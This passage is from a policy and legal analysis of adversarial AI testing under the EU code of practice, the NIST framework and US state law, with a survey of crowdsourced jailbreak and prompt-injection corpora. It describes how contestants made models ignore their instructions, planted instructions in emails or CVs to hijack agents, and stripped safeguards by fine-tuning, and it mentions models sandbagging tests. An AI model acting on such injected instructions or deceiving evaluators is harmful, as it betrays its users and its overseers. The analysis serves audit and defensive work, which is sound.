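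The three criteria closely follow a proposal from the year before the code. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) is a working paper by researchers at RAND and the think tank Interface, addressed to the AI Office and the chairs and participants of the code's working groups. It defines all three criteria in much the same words as the final glossary, and several of its suggested practices reappear almost unchanged in the code. It also includes a fourth criterion, portability, which means that different organisations can easily run the same evaluation on their own equipment. The code does not include portability as a separate requirement.

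Paskov and colleagues suggested that evaluators show external validity in red-teaming by documenting how they found and vetted the domain experts who took part, and how much access those experts had and for how long. The examples of external validity in the code's glossary omit this, although other parts of the code cover evaluators' qualifications and access. An auditor should still ask for this information, because it is hard to judge what a failed attack means without knowing who attempted it.

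The other change concerns reproducibility. Paskov and colleagues accepted that it may not apply to every type of evaluation, and wanted evaluators to justify its absence carefully. Appendix 3.1 requires it without that exception. This requirement is hard to meet in human red-teaming, because skilled people who repeat an exercise will try different things. A test that replays a fixed set of attacks is much easier to reproduce, so a provider that cares mainly about reproducibility might choose that weaker test.

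Providers can use open-ended human testing and still meet the code's reproducibility standard. They can keep the full transcripts, system settings and scoring rules, so that others can rerun the successful attacks and rescore the responses. This lets others check the findings, even though they can't reproduce the testers' creativity. Reading Appendix 3.1 as requiring more would be odd, because Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing.

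### Matching the skill of real attackers

A test can underestimate a model if the testers don't draw out its full capabilities. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation, using techniques such as better prompts, more computing time per answer, extra tools and fine-tuning. These techniques must also reduce the risk that the model deceives testers, including by deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging).

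The appendix sets two minimum levels for elicitation. It must match the model's expected use, so if customers will connect the model to a web browser and a code editor, evaluators need equivalent tools. It must also at least match what the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario could do. A few weeks of prompting may be enough for a scenario about a lone novice, while one about a well-funded criminal group may require custom software and a fine-tuned version of the model.

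But the provider writes the scenarios, which gives it a good deal of control over how hard the test is. If the scenarios include only amateur attackers, amateur-level attacks will meet the minimum. An auditor should check the scenarios before the test results, and ask why the provider left out any stronger attackers.

For protecting a model from theft, the code describes "non-state external threats" as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. It has no equivalent profile for people who might jailbreak the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has said that developers and testers still need to establish shared practices for elicitation.

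### Testing safeguards in proportion to their importance

Elicitation shows what a model could do if its safeguards failed, but providers also need to know how likely the safeguards are to fail. Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the provider releases the model. Possible mitigations include filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse and giving access only to vetted users.

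How a model is released determines which attacks are relevant. If people can use a model only through the provider's website, jailbreaks are the obvious threat. If anyone can download the model's weights, they can also fine-tune it to remove its refusals and run it without the provider's filters. Paskov and colleagues criticised Meta's safety evaluation of Llama 3 because it tested whether the model would comply with harmful requests but didn't account for people cheaply removing its safeguards through fine-tuning.

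Appendix 3.3 requires providers to test their safeguards, including under adversarial pressure. The more a provider relies on its safeguards to justify accepting a risk, the more thoroughly it must test them. For example, if a model can't give useful help with biological weapons even after expert evaluators have removed its safeguards and fine-tuned it, its provider can justify fairly light jailbreak testing for this risk. But if a model can give such help under those conditions, and its provider considers release acceptable only because a filter blocks dangerous answers, then testing the filter against a few thousand old attacks would be weak evidence that the release is safe.

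Providers must consider three things: how far the safeguards work as planned, how far people can get around them or already have, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. A single attack success rate doesn't measure the last of these. In Anthropic's public demonstration, for example, the same filters held for five days and then failed. A provider could look at whether success rates rise as attackers gain experience, or how quickly it can fix a newly discovered jailbreak.

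When a provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must also add a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation and safeguards that people circumvent. The code does not specify how large the margin must be or how robust counts as "sufficiently robust".

### Time, people and resources

Appendix 3.4 covers the working conditions of evaluation teams, which must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Examples of suitable qualifications are a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. A team of skilled hackers without a biologist might get a model to produce a recipe for a pathogen but be unable to tell whether it would work.

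The team also needs:

- adequate access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's internal workings
- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past results
- enough computing power for long runs and repeats
- engineers who can fix bugs, or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is

The appendix's only figure for time is at least 20 business days, which it describes as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. That period covers designing or adapting the evaluation, debugging it, running it and analysing the results, so only part of it is spent on attacks. The figure is an example rather than a fixed minimum. A provider that allowed a week could still comply if it was repeating a familiar test, but it would need to explain how a week was enough for a new one.

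### Best practice and the state of the art

Much of this depends on what counts as "state of the art". Measure 3.2 and Appendices 3.2 and 3.3 require it, while some other provisions, including Measure 5.1, require only what is "appropriate". The glossary describes best practice as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time. The state of the art goes beyond best practice, to "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology".

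A company may tell an auditor that all its competitors test the same way. This is evidence of best practice, but it doesn't show that the method is state of the art. If academic researchers have published a much stronger type of attack that no company uses yet, the companies' shared habits don't justify ignoring it.

The requirement has some limits. A recital allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. Another suggests recognizing alternative methods that are more efficient and at least as good for safety. The code also partly settles the timing problem that the Act leaves open. A material improvement in evaluation methods can require a provider to update its assessment, so a test that was state of the art at release may not stay adequate.

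The provider initially decides what counts as the state of the art and must be able to justify its choice to the AI Office. No body is responsible for certifying it. The Office's published views carry particular weight because signatories agree to interpret the chapter in accordance with its guidance. If the Commission fined a provider, the EU courts could review the decision.

The Office has started to develop those views one topic at a time. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, responds to experts' comments on the Office's proposed system for scoring outside evaluators and notes that the Office's views could change as the field develops. A month later, the Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on the state of the art in "embedded evaluations",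 in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company over an extended period. The Office is also paying for technical help. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, reports that it will develop biological threat evaluations for the Office as part of a group led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI.

Government institutes also offer guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the network of AI safety institutes, has nine member countries plus the EU. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, reports that members agree evaluators should set objectives in advance, include estimates of uncertainty and make their work repeatable in principle. Members had not settled how to test whole AI systems or how much information to share about dangerous capabilities.

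In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026). The document cites Appendix 3 of the code, but covers only automated evaluations, mostly of capabilities. It explicitly excludes red-teaming and other tests of safeguards, even when these are automated, and the interpretation of results. A provider therefore can't show that its adversarial testing is state of the art just by following this document.

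Several of its recommendations still make sense for adversarial tests. Evaluators should compare an automated judge's decisions with human judgements on a representative sample. They should keep full logs, including the judge's, and record whether safeguards were on and how anyone tried to bypass them. They should also refine their methods on one set of test items and report results on another. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests 70–80% of items for refinement and 20–30% for the final evaluation. A red team that spent a month perfecting a jailbreak on ten forbidden requests should therefore measure the jailbreak's success rate on other forbidden requests.

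Even the document's title doesn't settle whether it counts as best practice under the code. The code uses that term for what providers accept, but the network's members are governments. An auditor could reasonably use the guidance as a benchmark, but would need other evidence that providers had adopted it.

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 allows a provider to do less for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed, known as the safe reference model. The comparison is separate for each risk, so a new model might qualify for cyber offence but not for manipulation.

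A reference model must have completed the code's full process with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The provider must also have good knowledge of how the model works, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore serve as references without having gone through the process.

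The new model must then meet three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different risk scenario.
2. The new model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
3. There are no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe it has increased.

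If a model qualifies for a given risk, its provider can skip independent external evaluation for that risk and need not give outside evaluators access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates. No clause expressly excuses the provider from its own adversarial testing.

For adversarial testing, the weakness of this exemption is that the benchmarks measure capability. A new model could be slightly less capable than its predecessor but much easier to jailbreak. The third condition should exclude such a model, but a provider that has barely attacked it may not know this. An auditor should ask for a direct comparison in which equally skilled attackers try to break both models under the same conditions.

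If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work the exemption let it skip.

### Whether the terms are too open to enforce

Critics say the code leaves too much to providers. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that the code gives too little practical guidance on turning its high-level requirements into working risk management. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the governance research centre GovAI in October 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about biological risk. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their evaluations hard to compare. GovAI wants providers to report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse, and says some of its recommendations would need new guidance or a revised code.

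*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing are choices that shape a model's safety. Providers don't have to disclose them as choices. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing them. This would improve reporting on adversarial testing, because a team that stopped after a fixed number of hours and one that stopped when it ran out of new ideas can report the same success rate.

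*The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), written before the code was finalized, raises the opposite objection to vague terms, warning that they would leave the AI Office with substantial discretion over enforcement. Both objections can be right, since a provider may choose its own methods now and learn only later that the Office considers them inadequate.

The drafters argued that the code should be interpreted flexibly because AI develops too quickly for a narrow reading to remain effective. They also asked the Commission for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office. Paskov and colleagues also warned that rigid standards could do harm in such a young field, and wanted independent researchers to keep standards up to date. The argument for flexibility is particularly strong for adversarial testing, because if the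 code had listed the attacks every model must resist, developers would have trained their models against that list, and a good score would have meant very little within months.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers also choose how much risk is acceptable, but must define their criteria beforehand. The AI Office can therefore hold providers to their own thresholds and scenarios without first deciding what the state of the art is. It could object if the testers were weaker than the attackers in a provider's scenario, if nobody did any open-ended testing, or if the decision to release relied on a filter that nobody had seriously attacked.

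The Office would find it much harder to act against a provider that did all of these things, but less well than it could have. Suppose five competent testers spent 20 business days on a model, while a rival company used 50 testers for three months and found a serious jailbreak in the tenth week. To conclude that the smaller exercise fell short, the Office would have to say how much testing the state of the art requires, and the code gives no figure.

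## Using the NIST framework and finding where it has legal force

Unlike the EU's rules, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and nobody can pass or fail it. It sets no maximum attack success rate or minimum number of testers. A company can apply all of it or only the parts that suit its resources. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter with the main recommendations, says that they "do not constitute a checklist".

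The framework can still affect a court case. Texas law refers to NIST's guidance in one of its defences, and a company that wants to use that defence has to show that it followed the guidance. A customer can also make parts of the framework binding by writing them into a contract.

### The four functions and what they ask for on adversarial testing

The framework divides risk management into four functions. Suppose a bank wants a chatbot for its customers. Under Govern, it sets policies and decides who is responsible for the chatbot's risks. Under Map, it works out who will use the chatbot, what could go wrong and whether to build it. Under Measure, it tests for those risks, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them, such as fixing a flaw or accepting it. Govern applies throughout, and the bank should return to the other three as the chatbot changes.

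Adversarial testing falls mainly under Measure, which NIST splits into numbered subcategories. Seven are especially relevant:

- **Measure 1.3 (independent assessors):** involve independent assessors, or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system, in regular assessments.
- **Measure 2.1 (test records):** document the test sets, metrics and tools.
- **Measure 2.3 (realistic conditions):** measure performance in conditions similar to those of actual use, and document the measures.
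- **Measure 2.5 (validity):** demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development.
- **Measure 2.6 (safety):** evaluate safety regularly, and demonstrate that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely.
- **Measure 2.7 (security and resilience):** evaluate both and document the results.
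- **Measure 2.13 (the tests themselves):** evaluate how effective the metrics and testing processes are, and document the findings.

Measure 2.6 comes closest to a pass mark, but each organisation sets its own tolerance.

Measure 1.3 is weaker than it looks. A company can satisfy it using its own staff, as long as they didn't build the system, and the subcategory doesn't expressly require a record of who they were. An auditor should ask for their names and roles anyway.

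In another subcategory, Measure 1.1, NIST asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. If the bank tests only for jailbreaks, it should therefore record that it hasn't tested for indirect prompt injection.

### The actions that name red-teaming

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1, adapts the framework to systems that generate text, images and other content. It lists suggested actions under many of the framework's subcategories. For example, MS-2.7-007 is the seventh action under Measure 2.7. Eleven actions mention red-teaming, and two others (MP-2.3-005 and MS-4.2-001) mention adversarial testing.

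| Action | What NIST suggests |
|---|---|
| GV-3.2-002 | Consider adjusting roles for work such as red-teaming over the life of a large or complex system |
| GV-4.1-002 | Set policies for measuring risk in context, using standardised protocols and exercises such as red-teaming or independent external evaluations |
| MP-2.3-005 | Plan regular adversarial testing to find vulnerabilities and possible misuse |
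| MP-5.1-005 | Use adversarial role-play, red-teaming or chaos testing (deliberately disrupting a system) to find unforeseen failures |
| MS-1.1-006 | Get feedback from affected communities, through red-teaming or other structured methods |
| MS-1.1-008 | Define where red-teaming and similar exercises would help most |
| MS-1.3-002 | Carry out evaluations, red-teaming or similar exercises with people who know the context of use or represent the populations involved |
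| MS-2.7-007 | Red-team for misuse in attacks on other systems, for prompt injection, and for attacks on machine learning such as data poisoning |
| MS-2.8-002 | Document the instructions given to data annotators or red-teamers |
| MS-2.10-001 | Red-team for leaks of training data and of personal or confidential information |
| MS-2.11-002 | Include red-teaming in tests for bias |
| MS-4.2-001 | Conduct adversarial testing at regular intervals |
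| MG-1.3-002 | Monitor whether risk controls work, for example by red-teaming |

MS-2.7-007 covers the widest range of attacks, well beyond jailbreaks. Several other actions call for regular testing. NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof, which it believes supports continuously monitoring and updating AI security.

MS-2.8-002 matters for stored attacks. If contest organisers told participants to extract a secret password, most of the resulting attacks will be attempts to extract passwords. A provider that reuses those attacks therefore needs the contest's instructions as well as the prompts.

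Some actions are relevant to red-teaming but don't mention it. MS-1.3-003 suggests verifying that the people who run these exercises aren't directly involved in developing the same model. MS-2.5-001 advises against extrapolating a system's performance "from narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". MS-4.2-005 suggests documenting how the results of public exercises influenced design and release decisions.

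### What NIST says about crowds

The profile's appendix contains NIST's most direct advice on using the public as red-teamers. It treats red-teaming as a form of "structured public feedback", alongside focus groups, surveys and field tests. The quality of the results depends on the team's background and expertise, and NIST recommends diverse teams with knowledge of the field and of the social setting in which people will use the system. It describes four kinds of red-teaming:

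- **General public:** ordinary users, who need not be technical experts, bring their own experience to the task. They may receive instructions and materials. This kind of exercise "can be more effective with large groups".
- **Expert:** specialists test the system in a field they know, such as medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity.
- **Combination:** experts and members of the public work together when specialists are hard to recruit. For example, the experts could check or modify prompts that the public wrote. This may also cover more of the ways to attack a system.
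- **Human and AI:** a generative model works with human testers. This can cost less than using people alone, and people and AI may be better at eliciting different kinds of harm.

NIST therefore accepts crowds as a source of red-teaming. But by the public it means people who are expected to use the model or deal with its outputs. They are good at finding problems that ordinary users will run into, such as a benefits chatbot that misunderstands a regional dialect. Contestants who compete for jailbreak prizes may be much better than the average user at attacking the model but much worse at noticing the dialect problem.

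The combined approach suits a crowdsourced corpus best, provided experts check it. A biologist could discard "successful" attacks that produced useless instructions, or change a prompt to ask for something dangerous. But the appendix describes people testing a system and does not discuss reusing attacks from an earlier exercise on a different system.

NIST also recommends that organisations analyse red-team results further before basing decisions on them. Organisations that gather public feedback should follow requirements for research on human subjects and best practices such as informed consent and compensation.

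According to the appendix, existing methods of testing before release may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to how people will use the system. Laboratory results may not carry over to the real world, partly because small changes in a prompt can alter the output. Jailbreak tests "may not systematically assess validity or reliability risks". For example, a medical chatbot that resists every jailbreak could still give the wrong dose to a patient asking an ordinary question.

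### ARIA and the place of a fixed prompt set

NIST combined three levels of testing in a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) and published the results in NIST AI 700-2 (2025). Model testing used a predefined set of prompts, red-teaming had people try to break an application's guardrails, and field testing had people use the application as they might in everyday life.

The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. One application had to discuss television series without revealing spoilers, to represent protecting private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect dietary restrictions, and a travel planner had to avoid confidently stating falsehoods. Applications also violated their guardrails if they withheld permitted information.

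Seven annotators assessed 508 dialogues, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. Its example results for validity and reliability were:

| Application | Predefined prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

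NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because each did a different task. Comparing the tests of a single application is more useful. The travel planner's score with predefined prompts was a quarter of its red-teaming score, so a reader who saw only the first result would have thought the application much less risky. But the meal planner's highest score came from the predefined prompts. Each application's overall score equalled the highest of its three scores, which came from a different level of testing for each application.

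These gaps partly reflect how NIST calculated the scores. Scores for the two levels with human testers also included the testers' own impressions, and the annotators answered more questions for those levels. On the single question of whether the travel planner had violated its guardrail, the scores were much closer, at 3.00, 3.87 and 3.42. The pilot covered only three applications, with at most eight predefined prompts for each, so it can't show how much red-teaming usually adds.

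It does show that human judges can struggle with simple material. Before calibration, annotators answered the guardrail question 741 times for material about spoilers, recipes and travel plans, and in 111 cases (15%) they couldn't decide whether a violation had occurred. Judging whether instructions for a nerve agent would work is much harder.

Under ARIA's definitions, replaying a crowdsourced corpus would count as model testing rather than red-teaming because the prompts are predefined, even though people wrote every attack and used it in a live contest. These definitions apply only to ARIA, so a provider that uses "red-teaming" more loosely breaks no rule, but an auditor can still use the distinction to ask which kind of test took place. The pilot did not measure how well such a corpus works, since its predefined prompts were mostly ordinary questions, such as how to make hamburgers for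 someone with a nut allergy.

The questionnaire for red-teamers is also a useful model for record-keeping. It covered how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded, how much effort this took and whether they had to adapt their strategy. Auditors can't learn any of this from a corpus that contains only the successful prompts.

### Benchmark guidance and the framework's revision

Replay resembles an automated benchmark, for which NIST has separate draft guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, AI 800-2, which covers language models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation took comments on it until 31 March 2026. The announcement describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026)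 confirms that the draft's practices are voluntary. Following them could make a replay easier to check, but would not turn it into a different kind of test.

Two later drafts may also help testers. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced the first, AI 200-2, in August. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. NIST (2026) released the second on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. It classifies attacks on AI agents, for example by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A red team could use these categories to show which kinds of attack it tried and which it left out.

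The November draft uses "super intelligence" or "SI" where earlier NIST documents would have used "AI". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* traces this to an executive order of 29 September 2026 directing federal agencies to change their terminology. Legal definitions remain the same for now.

The framework itself dates from January 2023, and NIST is revising it, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026). Those changes need not affect security red-teaming, but they could affect the profile's advice on bias. Until NIST finishes the revision, companies should specify which version they followed.

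### Texas and Colorado

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans certain uses of AI, such as deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. As enacted, the act protects a defendant that discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is testing, which expressly includes adversarial testing and red-teaming. Another is an internal review, but only if the defendant substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

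The NIST condition therefore applies to internal reviews, not to testing. A company that discovers a violation by red-teaming doesn't also have to prove that it followed NIST. Under this wording, even a crude replay of old attacks might qualify if it exposed the violation.

A clean test gives no such protection, because the company hasn't discovered a violation. If the attorney general later finds one that the tests missed, the company can't establish this defence by showing that several thousand attacks failed. Those results might help to show that the company didn't intend the harm, but intent depends much more on what its staff knew and decided than on an attack success rate.

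The Texas act refers to the latest version of the profile, so a NIST revision could change what a company must do to rely on an internal review. A company should check both the statute and the profile before relying on the defence.

Colorado once planned to give the NIST framework a larger role. Its 2024 AI act required "reasonable care" from companies that use AI for important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Companies could show this care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the framework, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. But the act never took effect. After a federal lawsuit challenged it, the attorney general confirmed that he wouldn't enforce it while its replacement was pending (Lowenstein Sandler).

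The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave January as the starting date on 20 November. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that alignment with NIST is "no longer a codified legal defense in Colorado". Older guides that advise companies to rely on the Colorado defence are therefore out of date.

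Good records might still persuade Colorado's attorney general not to bring a case. His office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. But the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objects that such a statement doesn't bind future enforcement decisions. A company can't use the statement to demand that a court dismiss a case.

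Federal law could displace these state laws. An executive order in December 2025 challenged state AI laws, the Justice Department has a task force to litigate against them, and the White House made its own proposal in March 2026. But only Congress or a court can pre-empt state law, and by June neither had done so, according to GLACIS. Companies should check for later developments. Losing the Texas defence would matter little, though, if pre-emption also removed the Texas duties it applies to.

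### Other ways that voluntary guidance gains force

Even without a special statute, voluntary guidance can influence what courts and regulators consider careful. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that a related NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. Someone harmed by a chatbot could ask why its maker skipped a test that NIST recommended, and a maker that ran the test could cite the same guidance in its defence. Neither argument would decide the case alone, because a court would also consider the harm, the cost of preventing it and what other companies do.

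Some regulators have their own frameworks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, has given its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI (OCC, 2026). It has separate sections on testing, on documentation, and on internal audit and independent challenge. A bank could reuse records it created for the NIST framework, but should organise them around the questions its examiners will ask.

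Contracts are a more direct route to legal force. NIST's profile suggests that contracts should specify quality standards and security requirements (GV-6.1-004) and let the buyer evaluate the supplier's processes (GV-6.1-006). It also suggests that buyers check that contracts clearly assign liability for incidents, and ask suppliers to notify them of serious ones (GV-6.2-007).

A clause that only requires a supplier to "comply with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" gives the buyer very little protection, because the framework lets its users choose among its recommendations. The supplier could leave out red-teaming and argue that it had complied. A hospital buying a chatbot would do better to name the profile's version and the actions it wants. It could require prompt injection tests under MS-2.7-007 before every major update, the right to see the full results, and permission to run its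 own attacks. A government agency could put the same terms in its tender. If the supplier then skipped a test, the buyer could sue for breach of contract without proving that the guidance was binding.

Contracts can't always shift responsibility, though. Holland & Knight (2026) report that Colorado's new law voids clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving automated decisions. A supplier's promise of NIST alignment, even backed by an indemnity, may therefore not protect an employer that uses its hiring tool.

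### Proving alignment with NIST

NIST does not certify companies under the framework, so a company that claims to be "NIST-aligned" needs records to support the claim. Suppose the maker of the applicant-ranking tool claims this in court. It should first identify the documents and versions it followed, the subcategories and actions it chose, and its reasons for omitting others. It could easily justify omitting an action that concerns AI-generated images, since the tool only ranks CVs, but omitting prompt injection would be hard to justify because applicants control the text that the tool reads.

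The maker then needs evidence that it carried out the actions it chose. For MS-2.7-007, this could include the CVs in which testers hid instructions, the resulting rankings and the rule for deciding whether an attack had succeeded. The evidence should also include the instructions given to the testers, proof that they hadn't built the tool, and a statement of what the results don't cover. If the tests found a serious flaw, the evidence should show whether the maker fixed it, delayed the release or accepted the risk, and who decided.

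Dates also matter. The profile suggests setting minimum thresholds for approving a release (GV-1.3-002) and keeping a history of tests (GV-1.5-003). The thresholds should predate the tests. A table matching old tests to NIST's actions is weak evidence if the maker's lawyers drew it up after the lawsuit began. To use the Texas defence, the maker would also need to show when and how it discovered the violation. If it relies on an internal review, it must show that it substantially complied with a recognised framework as well.

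An auditor with these records could give an opinion on whether the maker carried out the actions it had chosen. The auditor should also examine that choice, since a maker could leave out the actions it expected to fail and then carry out all the rest.

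## Checking where a crowdsourced attack corpus came from

What a stored attack can test depends heavily on the contest it came from. If contestants only tried to make a chatbot print a harmless phrase, their attacks reveal little about weapons risk, even if there are half a million of them. Before looking at any success rate, an assessor should ask eight questions about the corpus:

- Who contributed, and did a few people write most of it?
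- What did the organisers pay for?
- Which models and defences did the attackers face?
- What counted as a success, and who judged it?
- How did the organisers remove duplicates?
- What did they withhold, and who can see it?
- When did they collect the attacks?
- Under what licence can others use them?

The paper that describes a corpus usually answers most of these. The provider should put the rest to the organisers and keep their replies.

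### Six collections and what they contain

Three of the best-known collections date from 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest, because the models they targeted are long obsolete.

HackAPrompt was an online competition with ten challenges. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries took part. They tried to make a model ignore its instructions and print either a set phrase or a hidden key.

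Tensor Trust is an online game about a pretend bank. Each player writes a prompt to protect their own account and tries to break into other players' accounts. An attack succeeds if the model outputs "access granted". *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) released the attacks along with the defences they targeted.

The Generative Red Team Challenge took place at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) describes it as the first public red-teaming event for leading companies' language models. Eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reports that the resulting collection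 contains more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics.

The newer collections mostly concern agents, which can use tools as well as talk. Gray Swan, a security company, hosts public contests on a platform called Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes its 2025 agent contest, in which participants tried to make agents break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft contest in which participants wrote emails to trick a simulated email assistant into sending an unauthorised message. In Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, held in late 2025, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful without giving the user any sign of it.

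| Collection | When | Attackers | Size | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | 2023 | 2,800+ | About 602,000 prompts | 3 models |
| Tensor Trust | 2023 | Players of a public game | 126,808 attacks | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| DEF CON challenge | August 2023 | 2,244 | 17,000+ conversations | 8 models |
| LLMail-Inject | December 2024 – April 2025 | 839 | 461,640 submissions | 2 models with defences |
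| Gray Swan agent contest | March – April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | 22 models |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 chats | 13 models |

These sizes are in different units, so a bigger number doesn't mean a better corpus. HackAPrompt's total combines 41,596 formal submissions (83% successful) with 560,161 prompts tried in a practice area (8% successful). A provider that claims to have "run HackAPrompt" could mean either set. Of Gray Swan's 1.8 million attempts, about 62,000 succeeded.

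Abdelnabi and colleagues count 208,095 distinct attack prompts, but some of these aren't attacks, because contestants sometimes submitted other text just to see how the defences reacted. A language model classed about 12,000 of the prompts as not attacks and almost 38,000 as unclear, though some of these may be attacks. Only about 3,000 prompts both got past the defences and triggered the email tool, and the organisers recommend using those to stress-test new defences.

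The largest comparable contest of 2026 appears to be Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which began in October and released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored its $300,000 in prizes (Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The targets were production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in real products. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the contest the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date, but Reflection AI is not neutral, since it was a sponsor. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announced a rival contest with a $100,000 prize pool.

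Another Gray Swan contest may have drawn more attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its test results, shows 4,508 red-teamers and 5.7 million attempts next to the entry for a November contest called Hazard Hunt. Those totals may not be for that contest alone, because the entry lists 24 models and the totals list 26. The tracker also counts every user message as an attempt, whereas the late-2025 contest counted chats.

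### Which defences the attackers faced

Anthropic's results with and without filters showed how much a defence can change a success rate. The collections differ widely in the defences that attackers faced. LLMail-Inject's organisers protected the models with several defences, including a commercial classifier and a language model acting as a judge, and told contestants how each one worked. In one set of levels, contestants had to get past all of them at once. Gray Swan's agent contest had no such external defences, according to Abdelnabi and colleagues.

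For the late-2025 contest, Gray Swan asked developers to switch off their usual filters, and most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Attackers could also read the agent's conversation with the user before writing their attack, which real attackers rarely can. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* therefore treats its success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection, not as an estimate of how often real attacks work.

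Conditions can also change between rounds of the same contest or game. The Tensor Trust dataset that Toyer and colleagues released in 2023 covers attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. *What Victims Take Away* (2026), a later study of the game, uses data in which players could choose which model defended them. In that data, GPT-3.5 Turbo faced 78% of the attacks on other players, and Claude Instant and PaLM 2 faced most of the rest. A provider should therefore record the exact release it used as well as the name of the corpus.

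### What counted as a success

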